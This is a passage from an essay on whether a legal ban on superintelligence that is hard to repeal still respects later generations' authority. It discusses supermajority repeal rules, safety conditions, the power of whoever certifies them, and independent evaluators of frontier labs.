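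Who does the measuring also matters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. This is better than a company certifying itself, but the company can stop inviting them. If the evaluators' findings could help end a ban, the law would have to guarantee their access, and somebody other than the developers would have to choose and pay them.

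### How hard is too hard?

A ban that is difficult to lift does not necessarily deny later people's authority. If voters in 2060 had to approve repeal twice, they would still have the final say. They would have little reason to see the rule as an insult to their judgment, because a decision to repeal might bind the people of 2150 far more firmly than the ban had bound them.

They might object that the legislators of 2026 needed only a single vote to pass the ban. Making repeal harder than passage is fair as long as a ban is easier to correct than a superintelligence. That difference justifies asking for more time and better evidence before repeal, but it is a weaker justification for a two-thirds rule, which lets a minority block repeal for as long as it stays united. A supermajority rule might be tolerable for a limited period, or if a smaller majority could lift the ban by voting for repeal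 again after an election.

The formal rule for repealing a ban is also a poor guide to how hard the ban would be to lift. The American Constitution can be amended, but no amendment proposed after 1971 has been ratified. An ordinary statute with an impossible safety test might be easier to end, as Wisconsin's was. Later generations' authority depends on whether a majority that has studied the evidence, and still wants repeal after an election or two, could get it.

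A ban can include safety conditions and still respect later legislators' authority if they can rewrite those conditions by the same demanding procedure that lifts the ban. They could then learn from the conditions what people in 2026 feared, and anyone who wanted to go ahead without meeting them would have to explain why. A legislature that removed a condition because researchers had found a better test would be using the ban as its makers should have intended. Removing it because a rival country was ahead would be the mistake they feared, but it would at least require two votes with an election in between.

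If later legislators could not change the conditions for repeal, whoever certified that those conditions had been met would hold the real power over the ban. Suppose voters in 2080 had supported repeal through three elections and independent laboratories had found a safe design, but a panel refused to certify it because the law demanded proof that nothing could ever go wrong. The ban would formally be revisable, but those voters would have no more say over it than if it were irrevocable.
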